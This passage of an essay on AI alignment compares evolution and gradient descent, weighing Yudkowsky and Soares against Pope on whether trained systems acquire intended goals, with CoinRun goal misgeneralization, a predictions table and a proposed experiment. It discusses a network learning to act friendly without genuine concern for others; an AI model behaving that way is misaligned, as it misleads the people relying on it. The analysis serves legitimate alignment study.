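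Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ and argue that this makes shared goals less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. That is too little to store a complete guide to when to deceive people, so selection favoured simple solutions, such as making an organism look like a good friend by making it a genuine one. A network trained by gradient descent can store vastly more patterns, so it could learn to act friendly in each situation without acquiring any general concern for others. They expect different results even if an AI were trained in exactly the environment that shaped humans.

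The argument is plausible, but they support it mainly by reasoning about what each process can store. They also say that evolution would almost certainly not produce the same values if it ran again from roughly the jellyfish stage. This applies Gould's view to motives, and the fossil and laboratory evidence doesn't settle that view even for bodies.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders chose which behaviour to reward, as AI developers do, and most dogs are safe companions. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts every weight instead of waiting for useful mutations. It can also teach a network complicated concepts, such as human welfare, that a genome could hardly encode. The essay concedes that understanding a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it. Choosing the reward doesn't guarantee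 the intended goal either, because the CoinRun researchers had complete control over theirs and their agent still learned a different goal.

### Predictions for two unlike systems

Neither side directly discusses two unlike systems that receive one reward, but their premises imply predictions:

| Systems trained on one reward | Yudkowsky and Soares | Pope |
|---|---|---|
| An evolving population and a network under gradient descent, in the same environment | Different goals | Probably different goals, because selection shapes brains only through genes |
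| Two different networks under gradient descent, with the same varied experience | Goals may well differ in new conditions | Similar goals, at least in situations like those in training |
| Two identical networks with different experience | Different goals are possible | Different goals are likely |

The two sides therefore disagree most about the middle case. If the evolution argument is right, the two networks could differ even with equal rewards. A participant in the online discussion *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* describes a severe version of this, in which similar evolutionary pressures might produce sets of values that lead to similar fitness and even similar behaviour, but a world that fully satisfied one set could be very bad according to another.

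The existing experiments don't settle the middle case. Agents with the same design learned the same wrong goal in CoinRun, while nearly identical versions of BERT learned different strategies. The evolution argument is mainly about whether a learned goal matches the objective, which is a separate question from whether different systems learn the same goal.

Researchers could test this directly in CoinRun by training a convolutional network, a Transformer and an evolved network on levels with the coin always at the end. They could then keep only agents with equal scores and move the coin. If all of them ran past it, the levels probably favoured the goal of reaching the end, whatever the learner. If some went for the coin, the design or the learning algorithm must have made the difference. Repeating the test after training with varied coin positions would show whether broader experience makes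 different systems behave alike, although they could still behave differently under some untested change.
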